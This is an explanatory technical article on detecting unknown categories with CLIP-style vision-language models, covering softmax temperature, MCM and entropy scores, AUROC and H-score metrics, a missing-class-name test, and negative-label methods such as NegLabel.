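# Detecting unknown categories under distribution shift in CLIP-style vision-language models

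## How CLIP labels an image and how a threshold rejects one

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is an image-recognition model that OpenAI released in January 2021. The user writes a list of class names, and the model assigns each image to the name whose text fits it best. A new task needs only a new list, whereas older classifiers have a fixed set of categories. Several later models, including ALIGN and SigLIP, work the same way and are also called "CLIP-style".

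CLIP always picks the best-fitting name from its list, even when none of them fits. Given the names "dog", "cat" and "horse" and a photograph of a bicycle, it returns an animal. Detecting unknown categories means getting the system to answer "unknown" instead, so that a self-driving car can hand control back to the driver, for example, or a diagnostic tool can pass the case to a doctor. Researchers call this task out-of-distribution detection or open-set recognition. It becomes harder when the images also look different from those used to set up the system, such as sketches instead of photographs, or X-rays from another hospital. One recurring failure is that tuning CLIP's text input on example images can make the model assign unknown images to known classes. Another is that a cut-off on the model's uncertainty can reject images of known classes that are merely hard to recognise.

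Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, define the known classes as those on the task's class list, regardless of what the model saw in pretraining. A wolf is therefore unknown whenever "wolf" is missing from the list, even though CLIP may have seen thousands of wolves. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) adopt the same definition in their survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, because CLIP's pretraining was so broad that the older test, whether an image resembles the training data, no longer suits the problem. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, define unknown images in the same way and call the class list the "query set".

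### Two encoders and one space

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. CLIP has two neural networks, an image encoder that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and a text encoder that turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. In the medium-sized version, CLIP-B/16, each vector has 512 numbers. Because the lengths match, images and texts are points in one shared space, called the embedding space. CLIP measures how close an image is to a text by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

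Training used batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. Each step adjusted both encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the roughly one billion mismatched pairs in the batch.

Labelling an image reuses this machinery. Each of the $K$ names on the class list goes into a short sentence such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns the sentences into $K$ vectors. The image encoder supplies one vector for the image. Let $s_k$ be the cosine between the image and the sentence for class $k$. A function called the softmax then converts the cosines into probabilities:

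$$p_k = \frac{\exp(s_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

The label is the class with the largest $p_k$, and $\tau$ is the temperature. The probabilities over the class list always add up to one, whatever the image shows, so none is left for a category outside the list.

### What the temperature does

Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.28 with "a photo of a dog", 0.25 with "a photo of a cat" and 0.22 with "a photo of a horse". These numbers are invented, but their size is realistic. In a test with 100 known classes, Ming and colleagues had to put the cut-off on the best cosine at only about 0.26 to keep 95% of the known images. The same three cosines give very different probabilities at different temperatures:

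| Temperature | dog (0.28) | cat (0.25) | horse (0.22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.3% | 33.3% | 32.3% |
| 0.07 | 48.2% | 31.4% | 20.4% |
| 0.01 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |

Dividing by a temperature of 0.01 turns a gap of 0.03 into a gap of 3, and since $e^3$ is about 20, "dog" gets about twenty times the probability of "cat". At a temperature of 1, the gap stays at 0.03 and the three names get nearly equal probabilities.

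CLIP classifies with a low temperature. It multiplies the cosines by the inverse of the temperature, which Radford and colleagues made a learned parameter. They initialized the temperature at 0.07 and capped the multiplier at 100, so the temperature cannot fall below 0.01. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Confidence Gap*, give 0.01 as the value that CLIP learned. Other models of the same type learn different values: *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) lists multipliers between 57 and 92 for its newly trained models, or temperatures between about 0.018 and 0.011. A threshold on one model's probabilities may therefore not suit another model.

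A low temperature is hard to avoid in classification. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so with 1,000 classes and a temperature of 1, even a cosine of 1 for the correct class and −1 for the other 999 would give the correct class a probability of only 0.7%. The high confidence that a low temperature produces is also fairly well calibrated. Liang and colleagues compared frozen CLIP's confidence with its accuracy on eleven datasets and found an average gap of 4.33%, though every image in those datasets belonged to one of the listed classes.

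A photograph of a wolf might have cosines of 0.25, 0.22 and 0.19 with the same three names. Each is 0.03 lower than before, but the probabilities do not change, and dog still gets 95.0%. The softmax depends only on the differences between the cosines, so the probabilities do not reflect that the wolf fits every name a little worse.

### Static and learned prompts

The prompt is the sentence around the class name. A static prompt is a fixed template in ordinary words, usually "a photo of a [class]". Radford and colleagues found that this template raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, by 1.3 points over the bare class name. Part of the reason is that bare names can be ambiguous. "Boxer" in a list of pets means a dog, but the text encoder cannot tell from the name alone whether it means the dog or the athlete. Adding "a type of pet" to the prompt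 removes the ambiguity. Frozen CLIP with static prompts and no training on the task is called zero-shot CLIP.

Small changes of wording can move accuracy by several points, and finding good wording by hand is slow. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, automated the search with a method called CoOp (Context Optimization). CoOp replaces the words of the template with $M$ vectors $V_1,\dots,V_M$, which sit where the word vectors of "a photo of a" would have been and need not correspond to any real words. In its basic form all classes share the same vectors, and only the class name $c_j$ at the end differs. A small set of $N$ labelled images, usually between one and sixteen per class, serves to train them:

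$$\min_{V_1,\dots,V_M}\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(g(V_1,\dots,V_M,c_{y_n}),\,f_n)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\big(\cos(g(V_1,\dots,V_M,c_j),\,f_n)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $g$ is the text encoder, $f_n$ is the vector of the $n$-th training image, and $y_n$ is its correct class. The fraction is the classification formula with the learned prompt inserted. The whole expression is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the correct class gets a high probability. Training changes only the $M$ vectors and keeps both encoders frozen.

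With sixteen images per class, CoOp beat hand-written prompts by about 15 points on average over eleven datasets. It raised CLIP-B/16's accuracy from 66.7% to 71.9% on ImageNet and from 46.2% to 46.7% on a set of sketches of the same classes. Every image in these tests belonged to a listed class, so the tests did not measure rejection. The sum in the denominator covers only the $K$ known classes, and training never includes an image whose correct answer is "none of these", which is one reason to expect that prompt tuning can hurt the rejection of unknown images.

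Terms vary a little between papers. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) uses "static" for CoOp's prompts because they are the same for every image. It also found that CoOp's vectors overfit the training classes.

### A new look and a new class

Two different things can change between the images on which someone sets up a system and the images it meets in use. Covariate shift is a change in how images look while the classes stay the same: a photograph of a dog, then a pencil sketch of a dog. Semantic shift is the arrival of a class that is not on the list: a photograph of a dog, then a photograph of a bicycle. With the class list "dog, cat, horse" and a system set up on photographs, this gives four cases:

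| | Familiar look | Changed look |
|---|---|---|
| Known class | photograph of a dog: answer "dog" | sketch of a dog: answer "dog" |
| Unknown class | photograph of a bicycle: answer "unknown" | sketch of a bicycle: answer "unknown" |

The right answer depends only on the row, but a score meant to distinguish the rows may also vary with the column.

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, distinguish covariate shift from semantic shift using the probabilities of an image $X$ and its class $C$. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images $P(X)$ changes but the relation between image and class, $P(C|X)$, does not. Under semantic shift, the reverse holds. This definition of semantic shift is an idealisation, since new kinds of object normally change the distribution of images too. Many common tests mix the two shifts. For example,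 Wang and colleagues describe a model trained on ImageNet that has to reject scenes from another collection, Places. Both the classes and the look of the images change, so a good result may come from detecting either shift.

For a long time researchers did not agree on what should happen to a known class with a changed look. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observed that earlier tests either left such images out or counted them as something to reject. They argued for accepting them, on the ground that a model is supposed to generalise. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, takes the same line: a blurry image of a dog is still an image of a dog. One of the three tests that Yang and colleagues built shows why this matters in practice. The system learns to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one source in Spain. X-rays from a hospital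 in Hannover differ in look and should pass. Bone X-rays and CT scans are medical images of the wrong kind and should not, and neither should photographs of everyday objects. On a simpler test with handwritten digits, a scoring method that counted as state of the art at the time accepted everything, unknown images included. (These experiments used small image classifiers rather than CLIP.)

Zero-shot CLIP has no training set for the task, so in practice "familiar" is relative to the images used to tune the prompts or choose the threshold.

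### Scores and the threshold rule

The usual way to get an "unknown" out of CLIP is to compute one number per image and compare it with a cut-off. If $S(x)$ is a score that should be high for known classes and $\lambda$ is the threshold, the rule is:

$$\text{answer} = \begin{cases}\text{the class with the highest } s_k & \text{if } S(x)\ge\lambda\\ \text{"unknown"} & \text{if } S(x)<\lambda\end{cases}$$

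Three scores are common, and all of them come from the same $K$ cosines.

The plainest is the maximum cosine, $\max_k s_k$. It uses how well the best name fits and ignores the rest of the list.

Maximum concept matching, or MCM, comes from Ming and colleagues and is the largest softmax probability, $\max_k p_k$. Its form is the same as CLIP's confidence in its own label, with one change: MCM sets the temperature to 1, where CLIP classifies at 0.01. At a temperature of 1 the scores crowd together just above $1/K$. In a test with 100 classes, the threshold sat at about 0.011. Since the cosines differ so little, MCM is then very nearly

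$$\frac{1}{K}\,\big(1 + s_{\max} - \bar{s}\big),$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average cosine over the list. In effect it measures how far the best name stands out from the average name.

Changing the temperature does not change an image's predicted class, but it can change which of two images gets the higher score and so looks more "known". Suppose image A has cosines 0.28, 0.27 and 0.10, and image B has 0.28, 0.25 and 0.25. At a temperature of 1, A scores higher (0.354 against 0.340) because its average cosine is lower. At 0.01, B scores higher (0.91 against 0.73) because A's two highest cosines are closer together.

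How much the softmax helps depends on the class list. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes and a threshold set to keep 95% of known images, Ming and colleagues found that the maximum cosine let through 69.1% of unknown images on average, while MCM let through 42.7%. With a list of 37 pet breeds, the maximum cosine did slightly better, letting through 0.1% against MCM's 1.7%. They also proved that, above a certain temperature, MCM lets through no more unknown images than the maximum cosine. The proof assumes that an unknown image has about the same cosine with every listed name except the best match. That is plausible when the image shows a plant and the list contains household objects, but less so when it shows a wolf and the list includes thirty dog breeds. Other papers adjust the temperature to the data, including *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*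 (2025), which uses MCM as its standard score.

Entropy, the third score, measures how evenly the probability is spread over the whole list:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and $\log K$ when all $K$ classes are equally likely. High entropy suggests an unknown class, so images with entropy above the threshold are rejected, whereas MCM rejects images that score below it. Miller and colleagues negate the entropy so that both comparisons run the same way. Entropy can distinguish images with the same MCM score. If the top class has 50%, MCM is 0.5 whether the other half goes to one rival or is split evenly among ten, but the entropy is 0.69 in the first case and 1.84 in the second. Entropy depends on the temperature as strongly as MCM does. For the invented dog image, with three classes and a maximum entropy of 1.099, it is 0.207 at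 a temperature of 0.01 and 1.098 at a temperature of 1. A poor image of a listed class can also have high entropy, so an entropy threshold may wrongly reject it.

Ming and colleagues choose $\lambda$ so that a high share of known images, typically 95%, score above it. Computing MCM requires no training, but setting the threshold this way requires a sample of known images, and the 95% holds only for images like those in the sample. Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, set the threshold without such a sample. They keep a queue of recent scores and choose the threshold that splits them into two groups with the least spread within each. They assume that the scores of known and unknown images form two separate peaks. Averaged over their datasets, this method beat every fixed threshold they tried between 0.1 and 0.9.

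### AUROC and the H-score

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen known image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unknown one. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect score has 100%. For example, if four known images score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and four unknown images score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the known image scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 81%. Calculating AUROC doesn't require a threshold. A related metric, FPR95, is the share of unknown images accepted when the threshold is set to keep 95% of the known ones, so lower is better.

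The H-score needs an actual decision for each image. Cao and colleagues write it as

$$H = \frac{2\,A_{\text{known}}\,A_{\text{unknown}}}{A_{\text{known}}+A_{\text{unknown}}},$$

where $A_{\text{known}}$ is the share of known images that the system both accepts and labels correctly, and $A_{\text{unknown}}$ the share of unknown images that it rejects. A known image that falls below the threshold counts as an error. This harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers. A system that rejects everything has 0% and 100%, for an ordinary average of 50% and an H-score of 0.

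The example with eight images assumes that every accepted known image also gets the right label. A threshold of 0.55 accepts three of the four known images and rejects three of the four unknown ones, for an H-score of 75%. A threshold of 0.35 accepts all four known images but rejects only two of the unknown ones, and the H-score falls to 67%. The AUROC is 81% in both cases.

If a change in the images' appearance lowers every score by a third, for known and unknown images alike, the ranking within the new images stays the same, and so does their AUROC of 81%. But the old threshold of 0.55 now accepts only one known image in four, and the H-score drops from 75% to 40%. AUROC also falls when a test mixes old and new images. The four new known images score higher than the four old unknown ones in only nine of the sixteen pairs, an AUROC of 56%. Pooling the old and new known images against the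 same unknown ones gives 69%, still well below 81%. So a method can keep a good AUROC within each style of image and still fail in use if its threshold stays fixed.

Results on real data show that the H-score depends on both the threshold and the unknown images. Cao and colleagues ran frozen CLIP on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and mixed in unknown images from other collections. When the unknown images were house numbers, CLIP labeled 83.6% of the known images correctly and rejected 98.4% of the unknown ones, for an H-score of 90.4%. When they were scenes from Places, it labeled 81.7% of the known images correctly and rejected 76.3% of the unknown ones, for an H-score of 78.9%. Accuracy on the known images changed by almost two points even though the model and those images were the same, presumably because the adaptive threshold settled at a different value.

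The two measures also differ in how they treat a known image that gets the wrong label. A cat that scores high as a "dog" counts as a success under AUROC but not under the H-score. Plain accuracy and the H-score can also change by different amounts. In *The Finer the Better* (2025), which tests a CLIP-based method on images in several styles, one component raised accuracy by 6.93% and the H-score by 16.36% over the baseline.

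Neither AUROC nor the H-score depends on how common unknown images are, because both treat known and unknown images as separate groups. But it matters a good deal to a user whether one image in a hundred is unknown or one in two. Miller and colleagues therefore rely mainly on precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, which falls as unknown images become more common.

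## Frozen CLIP when the true class is missing from the list

Miller and colleagues argued in March 2024 that categories can still be unknown to CLIP despite its broad pretraining, because the class list is always finite. They devised a test that measures how often a model makes confident mistakes when the correct class name is missing from the list. They ran it on CLIP and five other models that match images with text: ALIGN, CoCa, SigLIP, ImageBind and LanguageBind, all published between 2021 and 2023.

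### Testing every image twice

The test runs each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images through the model twice, first with all 1,000 class names in the list and then with the image's own class name removed. Any class the model picks in the second run is wrong, so the only correct response is "unknown".

This test used the small ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, which labelled 31,023 images (about 62%) correctly in the first run. A good score should make it possible to accept those answers and reject all 50,000 from the second run. The images that CLIP mislabelled in the first run are left out of the comparison. Because both runs use the same photographs, differences in style or image quality can't help separate the two groups, as they might if the unknown images came from another collection.

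| Model | Accuracy, full list | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, cosine | AUROC, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1% | 79.7% | 72.2% | 80.2% |
| CoCa | 63.4% | 79.0% | 73.2% | 80.5% |
| ALIGN | 65.2% | 81.0% | 72.4% | 80.9% |
| SigLIP | 75.7% | – | 81.0% | – |
| ImageBind | 76.8% | 82.8% | 79.2% | 84.3% |
| LanguageBind | 78.5% | 83.9% | 81.6% | 85.4% |

(SigLIP scores each name separately with a sigmoid function, which ranks images exactly as the cosine does, so it has only one entry.)

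An AUROC of about 80% still leaves only poor thresholds. With the softmax score, a threshold that keeps 95% of CLIP's correct answers (95% recall) accepts about 29,500 correct answers and 34,300 errors, the latter being more than two thirds of the answers from the second run. Only 46.2% of the accepted answers are correct, compared with 38.3% if every answer is accepted. For 95% of accepted answers to be correct, the threshold must be so high that it keeps only 3.4% of the correct answers, roughly 1,050 out of 31,023. LanguageBind did best here, but its entropy score still kept only 11.1%.

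These precision figures assume that half of all images are unknown, but the share may be much lower in use. At the threshold that keeps 95% of correct answers, CLIP accepts about 69% of unknown images. Leaving aside the known images that CLIP mislabels, about 89% of accepted answers are correct if one image in ten is unknown, and about 99% are correct if one in a hundred is. Precision rises only because there are fewer unknown images, since the threshold accepts the same share of them in each case.

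When CLIP mislabels an image in the first run, removing the true name doesn't change its answer, because the wrong name that scored highest is still on the list. So 18,977 of the 50,000 errors, or 38%, are mistakes that CLIP also makes with a complete list. The missing name causes the other 31,023, where CLIP falls back on its second choice. Some of those second choices are hardly wrong, since ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", for example. Miller and colleagues note that their method depends on accurate labels and that most datasets contain some label errors.

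### How removing a name can raise the confidence

The softmax compares the listed names only with one another. If $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ with the full list, and $y$ is the class whose name disappears, the new probabilities are

$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{1-p_y}.$$

When the true class is missing from the list, its probability goes to the remaining names in proportion to what they already had. For example, CLIP might give a photograph of a Norwich terrier 55% for "Norwich terrier", 40% for "Norfolk terrier" and 5% for everything else (the numbers are invented, but both breeds are ImageNet classes). Without "Norwich terrier" on the list, "Norfolk terrier" gets 0.40/0.45, or 89%. Any threshold on the top probability that accepts the correct answer at 55% would also accept the wrong answer at 89%.

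An image is usually easier to reject when its true class has no close relatives on the list. If "volcano" has 99% and the last 1% is spread evenly over twenty other names, removing "volcano" leaves each of them with 5%, and almost any threshold rejects the image. The difficult cases are mostly near unknowns, whose closest relatives are still on the list.

CLIP can clearly favor one class even when the image matches it poorly. In an example from *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026), "truck" is the clear winner for a street scene with a bus, although the image's cosine similarity with "truck" is unusually low compared with images of known classes.

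Comparing the second-run errors with CLIP's ordinary mistakes on the full list shows this overconfidence. The softmax score separates correct answers from both about equally well, with an AUROC of 80.7% for the ordinary mistakes and 79.7% for the second-run errors. But at 95% precision, 30.0% of the correct answers are kept when the errors are ordinary mistakes, against 3.4% when they come from the second run. Part of that gap arises because the second run has 50,000 errors and the first only 18,977. Miller and colleagues think the second run also has a larger share of errors with very high confidence, and their score histograms are consistent with this.

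### Why the raw cosine did worse all the same

The maximum cosine did worse than the softmax and the entropy on all five models where a comparison was possible, and its AUROC for CLIP was only 72.2%. It would be an obvious score to try if the softmax discards information about how well the best name fits. Removing the right name also always lowers the maximum cosine for images that CLIP labelled correctly, because it falls to the cosine of the second choice.

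A threshold on the highest cosine can misrank images because some photographs have higher cosines than others with almost every text. In another invented example, a clear photograph of a volcano has a cosine of 0.33 with "volcano" and 0.27 with each of several other names, while a photograph of a cluttered kitchen has 0.24 with its correct label, "spatula", and at most 0.20 with anything else. If "volcano" is missing from the list, the volcano photograph scores 0.27 and looks more "known" than the kitchen photograph. The softmax ranks them correctly, because "spatula" has a clear lead over the other names, whereas several names tie for the volcano photograph. Ming and colleagues had seen the same pattern in real data, where an image's cosines with different names are nearly uniform but the gap between the highest and the average is wider for known images.

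De la Jara and colleagues call the two kinds of information "level" (how high the best cosine is) and "sharpness" (how far it stands above the average name's cosine). The maximum cosine measures level, and MCM measures sharpness almost exactly. This distinction explains why the better score depends on the class list, as Ming and colleagues' comparison of ImageNet names with pet breeds had suggested. With a list of 200 bird species, unknown images from other collections, and thresholds that kept 95% of known images, MCM let through 26.1% of the unknown images and the maximum cosine only 3.0%. A picture of something that isn't a bird has a low cosine with every bird name, so level is enough. The ImageNet list is so broad that some name fits nearly any photograph tolerably. In De la Jara and colleagues' tests with ImageNet lists of different lengths, the maximum cosine fell further behind MCM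 as the list grew.

So relative scores beat the raw cosine in the two-run test, but that result holds for a long and varied list and can't be assumed for a short, specialised one. Sharpness is also unreliable for satellite images, which match no name sharply even when the right name is on the list. With a list of ten kinds of land use, MCM let through 99.6% of unknown images, against 57.2% for the maximum cosine. A similar problem arises when benchmarks change the image style.

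De la Jara and colleagues then combined the two by ranking each image against 1,000 unlabelled known images on level, sharpness and the original score, and using the lowest of the three ranks. An image therefore passes only if it looks normal on all three. Averaged over five tasks, this cut the share of unknown images that passed from 42.6% with MCM to 30.5%. However, with SigLIP 2, a newer encoder, it made the results on ImageNet worse.

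### Two attempts to repair the list

Since the list causes the problem, Miller and colleagues tried adding to it. One approach was to add negative words, which are random strings of two to eight letters such as "braxl". If an image fits one of these better than any real class name, the system answers "unknown". This method needs no threshold, although one can then be applied to the remaining answers.

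| CLIP with | Errors in the second run | Accuracy in the first run | Precision at 95% recall | Recall at 95% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no negative words | 50,000 | 62.1% | 46.2% | 3.4% |
| 500 random words | 41,428 | 59.9% | 48.1% | 3.3% |
| 2,500 random words | 35,092 | 57.3% | 49.8% | 1.6% |

With 2,500 random words, CLIP made 14,908 fewer errors and lost 2,366 correct answers, or a little over six errors removed for each correct answer lost. For the first 500 words, the ratio was about eight to one. But results with a confidence threshold barely improved, and they got worse at strict thresholds. For CLIP and ALIGN, the words mostly caught low-confidence errors that a threshold would have rejected anyway, while the confident errors remained.

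Random words helped ImageBind much more. With 2,500 of them, its errors fell from 50,000 to 22,872, but its accuracy dropped by 8.4 points. The words also removed some of its confident errors. Some strings worked far better than others. For example, "Awy" caught many unknown images with ImageBind, and nobody knows why. This suggests choosing the negative words carefully, as later methods do by mining thousands from a dictionary.

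Miller and colleagues also tried random vectors instead of words, with the same mean and spread as the class-name vectors. For CoCa, using 2,500 vectors removed only 134 errors. SigLIP's errors fell to 2,258, but its accuracy fell from 75.7% to 21.1%, so it was rejecting most of the known images as well.

The other approach was to add real class names, since a list of every possible name would in theory leave no image in an unlisted class. They extended the ImageNet list with names from WordNet, a large English dictionary that arranges nouns in a family tree. They chose names that were cousins rather than siblings of ImageNet classes and repeated the experiment with ten random selections. As the list grew, the models became worse at both classifying images and rejecting those from unlisted classes.

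Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, started with small groups of related classes from CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and added the names of the other groups step by step without adding any images. CLIP ViT-B/32 classified five kinds of insect with 81.2% accuracy when the list had only those five names, and with 57.0% accuracy when it had all 100. Accuracy fell by 21 points for medium-sized mammals, but only by about half a point on average for flowers. The loss depends on which names are added as well as how many, and three names chosen to confuse the model were enough to cut its accuracy severely. Ren and colleagues traced the losses to the text vectors. The vectors of different class names lie close together, so the correct name wins by a small margin and an added name can easily score higher. The image vectors were still close to the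 right names.

Longer lists also make unknown images harder to reject, because each added name is another that an unknown image may happen to resemble. De la Jara and colleagues tested MCM with frozen CLIP on SSB-hard, a collection of classes that resemble ImageNet's, using a list of 200 ImageNet names and the full list of 1,000. MCM accepted 61.1% of the unknown images with the short list and 88.7% with the long one. The known images differed between the two tests, so the longer list may not account for the whole gap.

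A longer list of class names covers more of what the system will meet but causes more confusion among those names. In the experiments with real names, the models tested in 2024 clearly still needed a way to answer "unknown", though the results do not rule out that a complete list could work for other models.

### More accurate models and newer ones

In 2022, Vaze and colleagues found that among classifiers trained on fixed classes, the more accurate ones were also better at rejecting unknown classes. Miller and colleagues found the same among their six models. They measured rejection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds. With the softmax score, this area rose from 71.5% for CLIP, the least accurate model, to 80.7% for LanguageBind, the most accurate.

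Some of that rise comes from the measure itself. A more accurate model has more correct answers against the same 50,000 errors, so its precision is higher even if it accepts everything (44.0% for LanguageBind, 38.3% for CLIP). AUROC doesn't have this bias, and more accurate models have a smaller advantage on it. LanguageBind's accuracy is 16 points higher than CLIP's, but its AUROC is only about 4 points higher. SigLIP is ten points more accurate than ALIGN, but both have an AUROC of 81.0% with their softmax or sigmoid scores. Higher accuracy therefore seems to bring only small gains in AUROC.

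The relation did not hold for object detectors, which find and label several objects in one picture. Miller and colleagues tested seven detectors that accept any list of class names, many of them built on CLIP. ViLD, the detector with the highest accuracy, had the lowest area under the precision-recall curve. On 4,952 photographs of everyday scenes, the detectors produced between about 20 and 300 errors per image when the names of the objects in the picture were missing from the list. At 95% recall, at most one detection in five was correct.

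All of these models are now at least three years old. De la Jara and colleagues, in July 2026, included two encoders from 2025, SigLIP 2 and PE-Core, in the same size as CLIP-B/16. Their test differs from the two-run one: the list stays complete, and the unknown images come from five other collections. The figures are the share of unknown images that MCM lets through when it keeps 95% of the known ones, with the 1,000 ImageNet names as the list:

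| Unknown images | CLIP | SigLIP 2 | PE-Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near unknowns) | 88.7% | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| NINCO (near unknowns) | 79.9% | 65.8% | 71.0% |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 31.9% | 30.5% | 28.0% |
| Average of all five collections | 60.7% | 52.1% | 51.1% |

The newer encoders are better by eight to ten points on average, but they still accept about half of the unknown images and most of the near unknowns. The raw cosine improved more than MCM did. With SigLIP 2, it accepted 55.8% of unknown images on average, close to MCM's 52.1%, whereas the gap with CLIP was 15 points. A likely reason is SigLIP 2's sigmoid loss, which scores each image-text pair independently and so gives the cosine more of an absolute meaning.

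Vision-language models that generate text answers also have trouble when the true class is missing from the list, even when "unknown" is an option. *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025) asked such models multiple-choice questions and withheld the true class in 30% of them, making "None of the above" the right answer. Most models picked one of the wrong classes, and they almost never chose "I don't know". The models guessed more when the wrong options were plausible. With implausible options, they chose "None of the above" more often, both when it was correct and when the true class was listed.

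### What "unknown" means for a model that has seen almost everything

The two-run test makes a class unknown by deleting its name from the list, although the same model recognised the class when the name was there. This is the right definition for a user with a fixed list, but it does not identify the classes that the model would fail to recognise even if they were listed. Those classes matter to anyone thinking of extending a list, because adding a name can help only if the model can match images to it.

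*What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) introduces OODConceptBench, a benchmark built around this second question. It pairs each image with one concept instead of using the usual class list. The concept counts as known to a model if the cosine similarity between the image and "a photo of [concept]" is above a threshold, and as unknown otherwise. The same pair can therefore be known to one model and unknown to another.

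Each model needs its own threshold because the cosines of different models are on different scales. Luo and colleagues took 2,000 ordinary images, 500 from each of four collections, one of handwritten digits, two of small photographs of objects and animals, and one of pets. They found each image's highest cosine with any of the benchmark's 553 concepts that have images, and set the threshold at the 1,901st smallest of the 2,000 results. A new image of the same kind then has at most a 5% chance that its cosine with even one concept exceeds the threshold. The thresholds were about 0.295 for CLIP ViT-B/32 and 0.13 for SigLIP 2.

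The concepts fall into seven categories, including fictional things, culturally specific things, fine textures, unusual viewpoints and objects with misleading text on them. The full set has 30,752 images. About half come from image generators, and some come from web searches. A harder subset contains the 14,285 images that CLIP ViT-B/32 matched least well with their concepts.

Across 37 models from 2021 to 2025, the best recognised 79.8% of the full set and 59.6% of the hard subset. CLIP ViT-B/32 recognised 60.5% and 15.0%, and the four versions of SigLIP 2 averaged 72.5% and 52.4%. Average recognition on the hard subset rose unevenly, from 22.8% for the 2021 models to 48.4% for 2022, 41.1% for 2023, 51.4% for 2024 and 52.4% for 2025. Recognition of culturally specific concepts in the full set fell from 77.8% in 2021 to 66.2% in 2025.

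Most of the jump from 2021 to 2022 probably comes from how the hard images were selected. All five models in the 2021 group are versions of OpenAI's CLIP, and three of them are B/32 models, the type used to select those images. Those three recognise only 11% to 15% of the hard subset, while the two B/16 versions recognise about 36% to 37%. The dip in 2023 is partly due to two models trained on small amounts of data, one of which recognises 1.3% of the full set.

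A more basic problem with the hard subset is that some of its "unknown" concepts may be mislabelled images. A low cosine between a web image and its concept can mean that CLIP does not know the concept or that the search engine returned the wrong picture. Luo and colleagues removed unusable files by hand but left ordinary search errors to the automatic filters, the last of which selects exactly the images with low cosines. The test also applies a threshold to the raw cosine, the score that did worst in the two-run test on ImageNet. It does not check whether another name would fit the image better, so an image of a wolf might well pass as "a photo of a husky".

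Still, the benchmark does show that the two meanings of "unknown" differ in practice. Luo and colleagues also ran the conventional test, with a fixed class list and the benchmark's images as the unknown ones. With a list of pet breeds, the AUROC was almost the same for the full set (83.0%) and the hard subset (83.1%), although all 37 models recognise fewer concepts in the hard subset. With the 100 class names of CIFAR-100 as the list, the AUROC for the full set was 39.5%, which is below chance, so the benchmark's images tended to score as more "known" than images that belonged to the listed classes.

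## Adding thousands of negative words to the list

Miller and colleagues added random strings to the class list, but these mostly caught errors that a threshold would have caught anyway. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents NegLabel, which instead adds 10,000 real words chosen to be unlike the known classes. CLIP stays frozen, and the method needs no training images.

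### Choosing the words and scoring an image

The candidates are the nouns and adjectives in WordNet. NegLabel encodes each one with CLIP's text encoder and computes its distance (the cosine with its sign reversed) to every class name. It scores the candidate by the 5th percentile of these distances, which for the 1,000 ImageNet names is the distance to roughly the fiftieth-nearest name. The 10,000 candidates with the highest scores become the negative words. Jiang and colleagues didn't use the distance to the nearest name because one odd class name could then decide the result. As a consequence, a word that is almost a synonym of one class name can still be selected if it is far from nearly all the others.

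The score is the share of an image's similarity that falls on the known names:

$$S(x)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_k/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{n_j/\tau}}$$

Here $s_k$ is the image's cosine similarity with known class $k$, $n_j$ is its cosine similarity with negative word $j$, and $\tau$ is 0.01. The predicted label still comes only from the known class names, so accuracy on known images doesn't change before the threshold is applied.

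Take the list "dog, cat, horse" and the invented dog and wolf images from earlier. The softmax over the three names gave "dog" 95.0% for both. Now add two negative words, "teapot" and "tundra":

| Image | dog | cat | horse | teapot | tundra | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 99.97% |
| wolf | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 27.9% |
| dog in snow | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 27.9% |

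The negative words separate the wolf from the first dog. But the dog in the snow gets the same low score as the wolf, because both images are more similar to "tundra" than to "dog" by 0.01.

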